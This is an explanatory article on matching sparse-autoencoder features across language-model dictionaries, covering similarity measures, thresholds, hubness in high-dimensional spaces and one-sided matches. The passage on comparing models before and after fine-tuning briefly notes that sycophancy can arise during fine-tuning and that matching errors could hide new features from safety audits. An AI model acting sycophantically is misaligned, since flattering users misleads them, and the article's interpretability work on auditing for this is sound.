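# Hubness and nearest-neighbour errors in matching features across neural representations

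## Features, dictionaries and the matching problem

Feature matching means deciding which features in one set correspond to which in another, where each set describes a neural network's internal representations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, match features to check whether a result repeats, to follow a concept from layer to layer of a language model, and to find what further training has changed in a model. A common method pairs each feature with the one that resembles it most. This method is simple and takes little compute, but in spaces of many dimensions a few points, known as hubs, can be the nearest neighbour of many others, which makes the pairings one-sided or wrong.

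### Activation vectors and features

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In Pythia-70m, a small open model that researchers often use, this vector has 512 entries.

Single entries, or neurons, make poor units of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A widely held explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that when features outnumber dimensions, some of their directions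 must overlap, so a reading along one direction also picks up part of the others. For matching, this means that a feature can have fairly close neighbours that stand for something else.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "feature" broadly, for any geometric structure in a model's activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects it. Work on matching mostly uses the word more narrowly, for a direction in activation space that a sparse autoencoder has learned and that should represent one concept.

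### How a sparse autoencoder encodes and decodes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. For an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries and a set of $F$ features, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard form, here with slightly different letters:

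$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i v_i$$

The first equation is the encoder. Each row of the matrix $W_{enc}$ detects one feature, and the bias $b_{enc}$ shifts that row's output up or down. The function $\sigma$ then sets nearly all of these outputs to zero. One version, TopK, keeps only the $k$ largest. The result, $z$, is a list of $F$ feature activations.

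The second equation is the decoder, which builds an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original vector. Column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the decoder vector $v_i$, the direction that feature $i$ adds to the reconstruction, and $z_i$ sets how much of it to add. An SAE's dictionary is the full set of features it has learned. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 8,192 features on the 512-dimensional activations of Pythia-70m, with 64 active features per token in the sparsest setting.

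Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while few features are active. Many SAEs encourage this sparsity by penalising the sum of the activations. Barez and colleagues point out that an SAE could reduce this penalty without activating fewer features, by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening every $v_i$ to compensate. The usual training procedure therefore fixes the length of each decoder vector at one. This also simplifies matching, because decoder vectors of equal length differ only in direction.

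### Why the numbering is arbitrary

The two equations don't depend on the order of the features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) illustrate this with a shuffled SAE in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. The shuffle uses a permutation matrix $P$, which only reorders a list, to replace $W_{enc}$ by $PW_{enc}$, $b_{enc}$ by $Pb_{enc}$, and $W_{dec}$ by $W_{dec}P^{\top}$. The feature activations become $Pz$, and the reconstruction is unchanged because $P^{\top}P$ is the identity. The shuffled SAE has the same features as the original, but feature 12 in the original may be feature 7,000 in the shuffled version.

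The order of features in a dictionary depends on the seed, the random starting point of a training run. The same problem arises between layers. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) note in *Mechanistic Permutability* that the i-th feature of one layer might correspond to the j-th feature of another. Comparing two dictionaries therefore requires matching their features first.

Real dictionaries differ in content as well as in the order of their features, so matching them takes more than finding pairs of identical decoder vectors. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. By their test, the two runs shared 42% of their features. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Meta's Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. A matching method therefore has to determine whether a feature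 has a counterpart, as well as which feature it is.

### Two measures of similarity

Cosine similarity compares directions. For decoder vectors $u$ and $v$ it is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length one it equals the dot product $u \cdot v$, so a single matrix multiplication gives the similarity of every feature in one dictionary to every feature in another, without running any text through the model. Paulo and Belrose compare encoder vectors as well as decoder vectors. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the absolute value of the similarity, which treats exactly opposed directions as identical.

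The measure makes sense only if both dictionaries describe the same space. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, could not apply it to the attention SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, because those SAEs work in 2,048 dimensions and the others in 2,304. Two spaces can also differ even when they have the same number of dimensions. Pythia-160M and a Mamba model of similar size, two language models with different architectures, both use vectors of 768 entries, but the first entry in one need not correspond to the first entry in the other.

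Activation correlation avoids this problem by comparing when features fire. A researcher runs the same $N$ tokens through both models and both SAEs, records the activations $a_n$ and $b_n$ of two features on each token, and computes the Pearson correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_n (a_n-\bar{a})(b_n-\bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_n (a_n-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_n (b_n-\bar{b})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are the averages over all tokens. A value near 1 means the two features fire on the same tokens in the same proportions.

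However, the result depends on the choice of text, and every example counts equally, including those on which a feature is inactive, as *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) notes in defining the measure. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared two text collections, at 40,000 tokens each, and found broadly similar results. But a rare feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire only about four times in such a sample, too few for a reliable correlation. For models that split text into different tokens, *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) cuts each model's token stream into windows that cover the same text before comparing activations.

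A feature's encoder determines when it fires and its decoder determines what it contributes, so two features can agree on one and differ on the other. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) therefore pairs features by decoder cosine and also reports the activation correlation of each pair. Neither measure establishes whether two features have the same function in the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) treats the effect of an edit on the model's output as a separate test.

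### The nearest-neighbour match and its threshold

Given a similarity $s(i,j)$ between feature $i$ of dictionary A and feature $j$ of dictionary B, the nearest-neighbour match of $i$ is

$$m(i) = \arg\max_j\, s(i,j)$$

that is, the feature in B with the highest similarity to $i$. Each feature in A picks its partner without regard to the others. The description of this rule in *Semantic Convergence* (2025) makes explicit that a feature takes its most correlated partner even if other features have already claimed it. (One-to-one assignment, the main alternative, uses every feature at most once.) The rule also never comes back empty-handed. If B has no feature for the concept, $m(i)$ is whatever happens to lie closest.

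As a safeguard, researchers usually accept a match only if its similarity reaches some threshold $\theta$, often 0.7 for decoder cosines. The 0.7 figure comes from Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), who studied which features of a larger SAE would add information to a smaller one in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They inserted features from a dictionary of 1,536 into a dictionary of 768, both trained on GPT-2, and measured the reconstruction error. Features whose highest cosine with any feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, while more redundant ones tended to increase it. They chose 0.7 after exploratory analysis, and chose 0.4 for Gemma Scope in the same way. Gerasimov and colleagues then adopted 0.7 as their test of whether two features match, and Lim and colleagues followed them.

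A cut-off for redundant features within one model has thus become a general test of whether two features are the same. Paulo and Belrose provide some independent support for a cut-off in this region. They found that the cosines of matched features form a high and a low cluster, and that pairs in the high cluster tend to have similar explanations. But the same threshold does not necessarily suit other settings, and Laptev and colleagues set separate values for each layer.

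A cosine threshold of 0.7 is not very strict geometrically. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, at which roughly half of one vector's squared length lies along the other. But it is far higher than chance would produce, since two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of around 0.04. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one of their dictionaries, which preserves its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other, no pair reached 0.7.

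Features for related concepts, however, can pass the threshold without having the same meaning. Leask and colleagues give the example of a small SAE with one feature for each of three colours and three shapes, and a larger SAE with one feature for each of the nine combinations. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and "blue square" points exactly halfway between them, its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.707, which is enough to pass. The example is idealised, but the same researchers did find features in large SAEs with high cosines to several features in a smaller one.

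### Three uses of matching

In the simplest case, the two dictionaries are trained on the same activations with different random seeds, so both similarity measures apply directly. The aim is to learn which features are reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in a chosen run, they recorded the share of the other 95 runs that contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average share was about 0.75. Many features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. A wrong match would make a feature that arose by chance in one training run look like a stable property of the model.

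Matching is also used to compare layers within one model. For a feature at the output of a layer, Laptev and colleagues find the most similar feature in the previous layer's output and in the outputs of the layer's two components, the attention module and the multilayer perceptron (MLP). High similarity to the previous layer alone suggests that the feature was already there, while high similarity to a component alone suggests that the component created it. Repeating this step traces the feature back through earlier layers. A wrong match would join two different concepts into one history, and the error would affect every earlier layer traced from that point.

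The last use is comparing two models, often a model before and after fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues call the search for differences in features or circuits model diffing, and say it matters for safety because troubling behaviours such as sycophancy can arise during fine-tuning. They also warn that fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an existing feature, which then looks new. A matching error would either make an old feature look new or pair a new feature with an old one, which would hide the new feature from the audit. An alternative to matching separate dictionaries is a crosscoder, an SAE trained on both models at once.

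Feature similarity tends to fall as the SAEs, or the models they are trained on, become more different. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, measured the highest activation correlation between each Pythia-160M feature and any feature in the comparison set. The average was 0.81 when only the SAE seed differed, 0.76 when the language model had a different seed, and 0.74 between Pythia and Mamba. Each feature's score is the maximum over a very large pool of candidates (nearly 590,000 for Mamba), and a higher score did not reliably mean a closer match in meaning. Pairs with correlations near 1 were mostly simple features that fire on a single token, while pairs between 0.3 and 0.8 often shared a more complex theme but differed in how strongly they fired on particular examples.

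All three uses therefore depend on knowing when the most similar feature is not the same feature. A feature may have no counterpart in the other dictionary, in which case any match is wrong. Or the counterpart may exist, but another feature is closer, or close enough to be accepted as a match. Lim and colleagues raise this second possibility for features in crowded regions of a dictionary, which could clear the threshold by matching a nearby direction instead of their true counterpart.

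## Hubs and why high dimensions produce them

If a feature in dictionary B is a hub, the nearest-neighbour rule matches it with many features in dictionary A and leaves other features in B unmatched. Engineers had found hubs in music retrieval, speech recognition and fingerprint identification before *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) gave a general explanation of why they occur.

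### Measuring hubness

In a set of $n$ points, the k-occurrence $N_k(x)$ of a point $x$ is the number of other points that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. Each point has $k$ neighbours, so the k-occurrences sum to $kn$ and their average is always $k$. A high value for one point therefore means lower values for others. A hub is a point with a very high k-occurrence, and an antihub is one with a k-occurrence of zero.

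To match features across two dictionaries, we list the $k$ nearest neighbours in dictionary B of each feature in dictionary A, then count how many of these lists each feature of B appears in. The average count is $k F_A / F_B$, where $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the numbers of features in A and B. Nearest-neighbour matching is the case $k = 1$.

Researchers use different thresholds to define a hub. *Class imbalance and the curse of minority hubs* (2013) defines it as a point whose k-occurrence is more than two standard deviations above the mean. *Hubness analysis*, in the Python package scikit-hubness, uses any k-occurrence above $2k$ by default. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) required a k-occurrence of at least ten times the average in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*.

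Measures of hubness for a whole data set avoid this choice. The oldest is the skewness of the k-occurrences, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their mean and standard deviation:

$$S_{N_k} = \frac{E\left[(N_k-\mu)^3\right]}{\sigma^3}$$

It is zero for a symmetric distribution and grows when a few points have very high counts. The Robin Hood index, which *scikit-hubness* (2019) credits to Feldbauer and colleagues, is easier to interpret. It is the share of places in the neighbour lists that would have to go to other points for every point to have the same count:

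$$H = \frac{1}{2kn}\sum_x |N_k(x)-k|$$

A third measure is the share of points that are antihubs. For $k=1$ this equals the Robin Hood index, because each antihub is exactly one place below the mean.

None of these measures is zero when neighbours are random. If every place in the lists went to a randomly chosen point, the k-occurrences would approximately follow a Poisson distribution with mean $k$, which gives these values by calculation:

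| $k$ | Skewness | Robin Hood index | Share of antihubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 37% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.005% |

So an antihub share of 10% is a clear sign of hubness at $k=5$, while at $k=1$ even 37% could be chance.

### What the experiments found

Radovanović and colleagues drew 10,000 random points with independent coordinates, either uniform between 0 and 1 or standard normal, and counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours of another by Euclidean distance. The skewness rose steeply with the number of dimensions:

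| Dimensions | Uniform data | Normal data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.121 | 0.118 |
| 20 | 1.541 | 2.055 |
| 100 | 5.445 | 19.210 |

In three dimensions, the k-occurrences looked like those of a random graph. In the normally distributed data with 100 dimensions, a few points had k-occurrences of several hundred, while the average was five. The hubs were the points closest to the mean of the data. A point's distance from the mean had almost no correlation with its k-occurrence in three dimensions, but the correlation was about −0.87 in 100 dimensions for both kinds of data.

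The same researchers then measured 50 real data sets, including gene-expression measurements and collections of text. Skewness again rose with the number of dimensions (rank correlation 0.62), but it was often much lower than in random data with the same number of dimensions.

The explanation is intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of dimensions needed to account for the distances between the points. Points along a straight line have an intrinsic dimension of one, even in a 500-dimensional space. Across the 50 data sets, the correlation between skewness and estimated intrinsic dimension was 0.80.

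A shuffling test by Radovanović and colleagues supports this reading. They randomly reordered the values within each column of a data set, which preserves each column's distribution but destroys the dependence between columns. This raises the intrinsic dimension to the full number of columns. For isolet1, a set of spoken-letter recordings with 617 columns and an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 14, the skewness rose from 1.1 to 6.5. It also rose for most of the other high-dimensional data sets. For a dictionary of decoder vectors, the width of the model's activation vector is therefore only an upper limit on the intrinsic dimension that matters for hubness.

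Real data also tend to form clusters, and the hubs then sit near the cluster centres. In the isolet1 data set, k-occurrence had a correlation of −0.31 with distance from the overall mean and −0.76 with distance from the nearest cluster centre. The researchers chose the number of clusters that made the second correlation strongest. This somewhat favours the cluster explanation, but the gap is large and appears in most of the data sets.

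### Why central points become hubs

The mechanism is easy to calculate for standard normal data. Let $z$ be a candidate neighbour and $q$ a random query, both with $d$ independent standard normal coordinates. The squared length of each vector has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. In 512 dimensions, the mean is 512 and the standard deviation is 32, so nearly all points lie in a thin shell around the centre.

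The squared distance between query and candidate is

$$|q-z|^2 = |q|^2 + |z|^2 - 2\,q\cdot z$$

Averaged over all queries, the first term is $d$ and the last is zero, so

$$E_q\,|q-z|^2 = d + |z|^2$$

A candidate with a smaller squared length is therefore closer to queries on average, whatever its direction. If its squared length is two standard deviations below the mean, its average squared distance is $2\sqrt{2d}$ lower than a typical candidate's.

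Whether this advantage matters depends on how much the squared distance varies from query to query. The term $|q|^2$ has variance $2d$, and the term $2\,q\cdot z$ has variance $4|z|^2$, which is close to $4d$. The two are uncorrelated, so the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{6d}$. The advantage divided by the spread is

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2d}}{\sqrt{6d}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 1.15$$

The $d$ cancels. With 512 dimensions the advantage is 64 and the spread about 55, and with 5,000 dimensions the ratio is the same.

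This is why hubs persist despite distance concentration, the tendency of all distances in a high-dimensional space to become nearly equal. In *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, Lopez Fune (2026) derives this concentration for vectors with independent coordinates, showing that the mean distance grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$ while the standard deviation stays bounded. For standard normal data in 512 dimensions, the typical distance between two random points is 32, with a standard deviation of about 1. The central point's advantage, converted from squared to ordinary distance, is also about 1. Although this is small compared with 32, nearest-neighbour search only ranks distances, so the advantage matters because it is about as large as their spread.

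The ratio of 1.15 understates the advantage. The term $|q|^2$ is the same for every candidate, so it cannot affect which one is nearest. Without this term, the spread is $2\sqrt{d}$ and the ratio is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

Such an advantage has a large effect because only extreme values get into a neighbour list. With 10,000 points and $k=5$, a candidate must be among the closest 0.05%. A normal approximation, which becomes exact as $d$ grows, gives the expected k-occurrence of candidates with different squared lengths:

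| Squared length of the candidate | Expected number of lists |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.3 |
| Two standard deviations below average | 45 |
| Three standard deviations below average | 280 |

The average over all candidates is still five, but a candidate of average length is probably an antihub. These figures fit the several hundred occurrences that Radovanović and colleagues observed in 100 dimensions.

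In few dimensions the approximation fails, because a large sample contains points much closer to the query than the centre of the data is. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026), a paper on evaluating image generators, derives the dimension at which this changes for normally distributed data. At that dimension, the typical squared distance from a point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour equals the average squared distance to the centre. Geometry also limits the size of a hub in low dimensions. A point can be the nearest neighbour of at most 2 others on a line, 5 in a plane and 12 in three dimensions, but the limit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

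Part of the argument holds for any distribution, not just the normal. Hara, Suzuki and colleagues (2016), in *Flattening the Density Gradient for Eliminating Spatial Centrality to Reduce Hubness*, prove that a point closer to the centroid has a lower average squared distance to the data. They also tested whether this centrality causes the hubs. In 1,000 normally distributed points with 1,000 dimensions, the skewness for $k=10$ was 2.83. When they subtracted each point's squared distance to the centroid from its squared distances to the other points, the skewness fell to 0.38, close to the 0.32 that random neighbour lists would give.

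Language models contain an extreme case of hubness. A model stores a table with one vector, or row, for each token in its vocabulary. Quemy (2026) found that many of these tables include a group of very short rows near the origin, as reported in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*. Two ordinary rows of length $\rho$ with unrelated directions are about $1.41\rho$ apart, while a very short row is about $\rho$ from each of them. The short rows therefore become the nearest neighbours of thousands of tokens.

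In Quemy's main result, a standard estimator gave Pythia's token tables an intrinsic dimension that rose from 27 in the 160M model to 122 in the 12B model. With the shortest tenth of the rows removed, the estimates were between about 10 and 17 at every size. Radovanović and colleagues used an estimator of the same family, so hubs may also have inflated some of their estimates, and with them the correlation of 0.80 between hubness and intrinsic dimension. The shuffling test avoids this problem because it doesn't use an estimate of intrinsic dimension.

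### Dimension, density and boundaries

In 2013 Low, Borgelt, Stober and Nürnberger disputed that high dimension is the real cause of hubs in *The Hubness Phenomenon: Fact or Artifact?* According to Salvy and colleagues' summary, they argued that hubs come from density gradients, which are changes in how densely points fill different parts of the space. A point's nearest neighbour is more likely to lie on the denser side, so points in dense regions appear in more neighbour lists.

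This also holds for uniform data in a cube, even though their density is constant inside it. The density drops to zero at the faces, so a point near a face has neighbours only further in. In high dimensions, nearly every point is near a face. By calculation, 87% of uniformly spread points in a 100-dimensional unit cube lie within 0.01 of at least one face.

The best evidence for Low and colleagues' position comes from a space without edges, the surface of a sphere. Salvy and colleagues drew 20,000 points in 32 dimensions, once from a standard normal distribution and once uniformly from the sphere's surface. Only the normal data had hubs.

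Radovanović and colleagues had already recognised such exceptions. They discuss a 1985 theorem by Newman and Rinott about points with independent, identically distributed coordinates. The result depends on a correlation $\beta$, which measures whether a coordinate value close to a second point's is also more likely to be close to a third point's. If $\beta$ is zero, no position makes a point more likely to be close to others, and the number of points that have a given point as their nearest neighbour tends to a Poisson distribution with mean 1. If $\beta$ is positive, nearly all points become antihubs and a few become enormous hubs. For standard normal data and squared Euclidean distance, $\beta$ is 1/4.

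The theorem takes the number of dimensions to infinity before the number of points. In the settings that Radovanović and colleagues review, the opposite order produces no hubs. SAE dictionaries contain more features than dimensions, for instance 8,192 features in 512 dimensions, but a ratio of this size does not prevent hubs. The synthetic experiments produced strong hubs with 10,000 points in 100 dimensions.

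Hara and colleagues, including Radovanović, largely settle the dispute by arguing that hubs need both a density gradient and high dimension. Normally distributed data on a line have a density gradient, but no point there can be the nearest neighbour of more than two others. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere lack a density gradient. *Class imbalance and the curse of minority hubs* adds that data without boundaries, like these, are rare in practice. Decoder vectors lie on a sphere, so they come closer to this exception than most data do, and how close depends on how evenly they cover the sphere.

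### Vectors of length one

For two vectors of length one, $|u-v|^2 = 2 - 2\,u\cdot v$, so the nearest neighbour by distance is also the one with the highest cosine similarity. Since all candidates have the same length, none has the advantage of being shorter. This explains the one clear exception in the synthetic experiments of Radovanović and colleagues, who found no hubs when they used cosine distance on standard normal vectors, which have directions spread evenly over the sphere.

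If the directions are uneven, an advantage returns in another form. Let $u_1,\dots,u_n$ be the decoder vectors of dictionary A, which act as queries, and let $m$ be their mean. The average similarity of a candidate $v$ from dictionary B to all of them is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i\cdot v = m\cdot v = |m|\cos(m,v)$$

A candidate's average advantage is thus proportional to its cosine with the mean vector. Subtracting $m$ from every query makes this average zero for all candidates, so centring removes this source of hubs. In this formula, A's mean determines which features of B become hubs, so a search in the opposite direction can have its own hubs.

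Centring does not remove hubs that come from clusters. If one part of the sphere is crowded, a vector in the middle of it can be the nearest neighbour of many vectors around it, even when the mean of the whole set is zero. Quemy found such a cluster in GLM-4.7. Scaling token rows to length one removed the effect of the short rows in nearly every model, but GLM-4.7 had 485 near-zero rows that all pointed in the same direction. On the sphere they formed a single dense spot that supplied all five nearest neighbours of the tokens around it.

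Salvy and colleagues measured the effect of scaling to length one on image and audio embeddings, the vectors that trained networks compute for these inputs. On average, scaling reduced the share of antihubs at $k=5$ from 20% to 12%, and the k-occurrence of points in the top 1% fell from 8.8 to 6.0 times the average. Length therefore explains part of the hubness in these embeddings, and uneven directions must explain most of what remains.

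### What this predicts for decoder vectors

Decoder vectors usually have length one, so hubs among them can come only from a shared mean direction or from clusters. The decoder bias can absorb the average activation vector, which makes the features less likely to share its direction, but training does not force the mean of the decoder vectors to be zero.

An example shows how strong the effect of the mean could be. Suppose two dictionaries, A and B, of 8,192 features in 512 dimensions each have a mean vector of length 0.2, pointing the same way. The average cosine between a feature in A and a feature in B is then 0.04, with a standard deviation of about 0.044. A feature in B that has a cosine of 0.6 with the mean direction has an average cosine of 0.12 with the features in A, nearly two standard deviations above the overall average.

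The hub hardly affects matching for a feature in A that has a true counterpart in B. If the counterpart has a cosine of 0.9, the hub's cosine would have to be about 18 standard deviations above its average to displace it. For a feature without a counterpart, the best match among thousands of unrelated candidates has a cosine of only about 0.2, and the hub's cosine exceeds that around 2% or 3% of the time. If no feature in A had a counterpart, the hub would be the nearest neighbour of roughly 200 of them, compared with an average of one for features in B.

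Work on nearest-neighbour search supports the same division. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (Ting, Washio and colleagues, 2021) summarises Beyer and colleagues' conditions for nearest neighbours to be meaningful in high dimensions. Searching for an exact match or for members of the query's own cluster is still meaningful, but searching for the nearest neighbour of a query that belongs to no cluster is not, because all the candidates are about equally far away. Lopez Fune adds that the gap between the best and second-best cosine shrinks as dimensions increase, so a small disturbance can change which candidate comes first. In feature matching, a new seed or a little further training could be such a disturbance.

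A threshold of 0.7 would remove most matches to a hub like the one in the worked example, since most of them would have cosines near 0.2. But the hub would distort analyses that accept every nearest neighbour or average the highest similarities without a cut-off.

Hubs that pass the threshold have to come from clusters. If many features each have a cosine of 0.7 with the same hub and otherwise point in unrelated directions, their cosines with each other are about $0.7^2$, or 0.49. That is more than ten times the typical absolute cosine of random directions in 512 dimensions. A group of related features around a broader one would have this shape, like the "blue square" and "blue" features in Leask and colleagues' example. A threshold therefore offers the least protection in the crowded regions that Lim and colleagues describe.

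These predictions rest on geometry and assumed numbers. Hubs could be mild in real dictionaries if the mean is close to zero and there are few dense clusters. Testing this requires measurements on SAE features.

### Hubs in image and language models

Measurements on other neural representations show that training does not by itself produce evenly spread vectors. Salvy and colleagues examined 17 combinations of a data set and an embedding model, with $k=5$, and found hubness in all of them:

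| Embedding model and data | Dimensions | Antihubs | k-occurrence of the top 1%, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP, Free Music Archive | 1,024 | 9% | 4.9 times |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 1,024 | 10% | 4.4 times |
| DINOv3, ImageNet | 4,096 | 20% | 8.0 times |
| VGG16, LSUN Bedroom | 4,096 | 31% | 16.6 times |

Without hubness, fewer than 1% of the points would be antihubs, and the top 1% would have slightly more than twice the average k-occurrence. DINOv2, an image model from Meta, has the mildest hubness of the image encoders, but even in its embedding one ImageNet picture in ten is never among the five nearest neighbours of any other picture. The embeddings with more dimensions mostly have stronger hubness, but the models also differ in architecture and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension.

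However, a hub is not always an error. Nielsen and colleagues studied next-token prediction in five language models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Pythia, Llama and Mistral. They treated each context as a query and the vocabulary tokens as candidates, with the most probable next token as the nearest. With 50,000 contexts from each of three text collections and $k=10$, the skewness was above 40 in every case. In every model, at least one token was among the ten most probable continuations of more than 10,000 contexts.

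These hubs were mostly common tokens such as "the", "and", commas and line breaks. Their k-occurrences tended to be higher for tokens that appeared more often in the particular text. For Pythia on a sample of the Pile, a large and varied text collection, k-occurrence had a correlation of 0.71 with token frequency in the Pile, but only 0.25 with frequency in a collection of books. Pythia's top prediction was also right more often when it was a hub (39% of the time) than when it was another token (28%).

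Nielsen and colleagues prove that this comparison is free of distance concentration as long as the model does not give all tokens nearly equal probability. They contrast its hubs with the "nuisance hubs" that appeared when they compared a model's internal vectors directly with each other. Feature matching also compares vectors directly, and it allows fewer legitimate hubs. Thousands of contexts can correctly continue with "the", but one feature cannot be the same as hundreds of different ones. At most, it can be a broad feature that overlaps with many narrower ones.

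Radovanović and colleagues used 50 real data sets with class labels to measure how often a point and its neighbour belonged to different classes. The share of these mismatches had almost no correlation with the skewness of the k-occurrences (−0.08) or with intrinsic dimension (0.03), but it correlated strongly with how often points of different classes fell into the same cluster (0.85). The tendency of mismatches to collect on the hubs did increase with intrinsic dimension (0.39). If the same holds for features, wrong matches would be likely to collect on the hubs when the counts are skewed, but their number would depend mainly on how often features with different meanings lie close together.

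## One-sided and many-to-one matches

Nearest-neighbour matching can be one-sided even though cosine similarity is symmetric. A feature $b$ in dictionary B is the nearest neighbour of a feature $a$ in dictionary A when $b$ is more similar to $a$ than any other feature in B is. Another feature in A may still be more similar to $b$ than $a$ is, in which case $a$ is not the nearest neighbour of $b$.

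Nearest-neighbour matches can be one-sided. If three points lie on a line at 0, 2 and 3, the nearest neighbour of 0 is 2, but the nearest neighbour of 2 is 3. Hubs make such cases common. Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012) explain why in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, for neighbours within a single data set. A hub is on the neighbour lists of very many points, but its own list has only $k$ places, so most of those points cannot be on it.

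Each feature in dictionary B has only one nearest neighbour in dictionary A. If the $F_A$ features in A have $D$ different nearest neighbours in B, at most $D$ of these matches can be mutual, so at least $F_A - D$ are one-sided. When the dictionaries are equal in size, the share of one-sided matches is therefore at least the share of antihubs in B, the features that are no A feature's nearest neighbour. That share would be about 37% if neighbours were random, and hubs raise it.

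### An example with four features

Suppose dictionaries A and B have four features each, with these cosine similarities:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| a2 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| a3 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| a4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Suppose also that a1, a2 and a3 stand for the same concepts as b1, b2 and b3, and that a4 has no counterpart in B.

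Every row has its highest value in the first column, so all four features in A are matched to b1. Its k-occurrence is 4, and b2, b3 and b4 are antihubs. The highest value in each column matches b1 to a1, b2 to a2, b3 to a3 and b4 to a4, so only a1 and b1 are matched in both directions.

Real vectors can have these cosines, even if b1 to b4 are all perpendicular to one another. But a1 to a4 cannot all be perpendicular, because the squared cosines between one vector and a set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, and those in the b1 column add up to 1.65. This overlap among the features in A makes b1 the kind of hub that arises in a crowded region and can pass a threshold.

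### A right count with wrong partners

With a threshold of 0.5, the search from A accepts the matches for a1, a2 and a3 and rejects the match for a4, whose best cosine is 0.40. A researcher would correctly report that three of the four features have a counterpart, but two of the three matches are wrong, because a2 and a3 belong with b2 and b3. The search from B with the same threshold also finds three matches, all correct.

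Changing the threshold does not help:

| Threshold | Accepted matches from A | Right partners |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

A threshold can remove a wrong match but cannot replace it with the correct one. The wrong match a2–b1 also has a higher cosine (0.70) than the correct matches a2–b2 (0.65) and a3–b3 (0.55), so a stricter threshold would discard both correct matches before the wrong one. Mutual-neighbour filtering would keep only a1–b1, while CSLS and one-to-one assignment would also match a2 and a3 correctly.

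Researchers need to match a feature to the right partner when they trace it through layers or copy its label from one dictionary to another, but they need only the number of matched features to estimate how many features two training runs share.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* pairs features by activation correlation, then scores how well the two sets of paired decoder vectors align. Many-to-one pairs distorted the score for layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m, which was 0.03 with those pairs and 0.35 without them. This case was an outlier, since removing many-to-one pairs raised the score only slightly for most layer pairs and lowered it for a few.

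### Unequal dictionary sizes

The cosines in the example don't show why several features match b1. If b1 stood for "colour" and a1, a2 and a3 for "red", "green" and "blue", all three matches would be sensible with the same cosines. Features can share a partner because it is a hub, which is an artifact of geometry. They can also share one for reasons that aren't geometric artifacts: the dictionaries differ in size, a broad feature has split into narrow ones, or some features have no counterpart but still receive a match.

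Dictionary size is the easiest cause of many-to-one matches to check. Leask and colleagues compared a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features with one of 768, so each feature in the smaller dictionary is chosen as a nearest neighbour twice on average. They found that 657 features in the larger dictionary had low similarity to everything in the smaller one. The remaining 879 have at most 768 partners, so some must share a partner regardless of the geometry.

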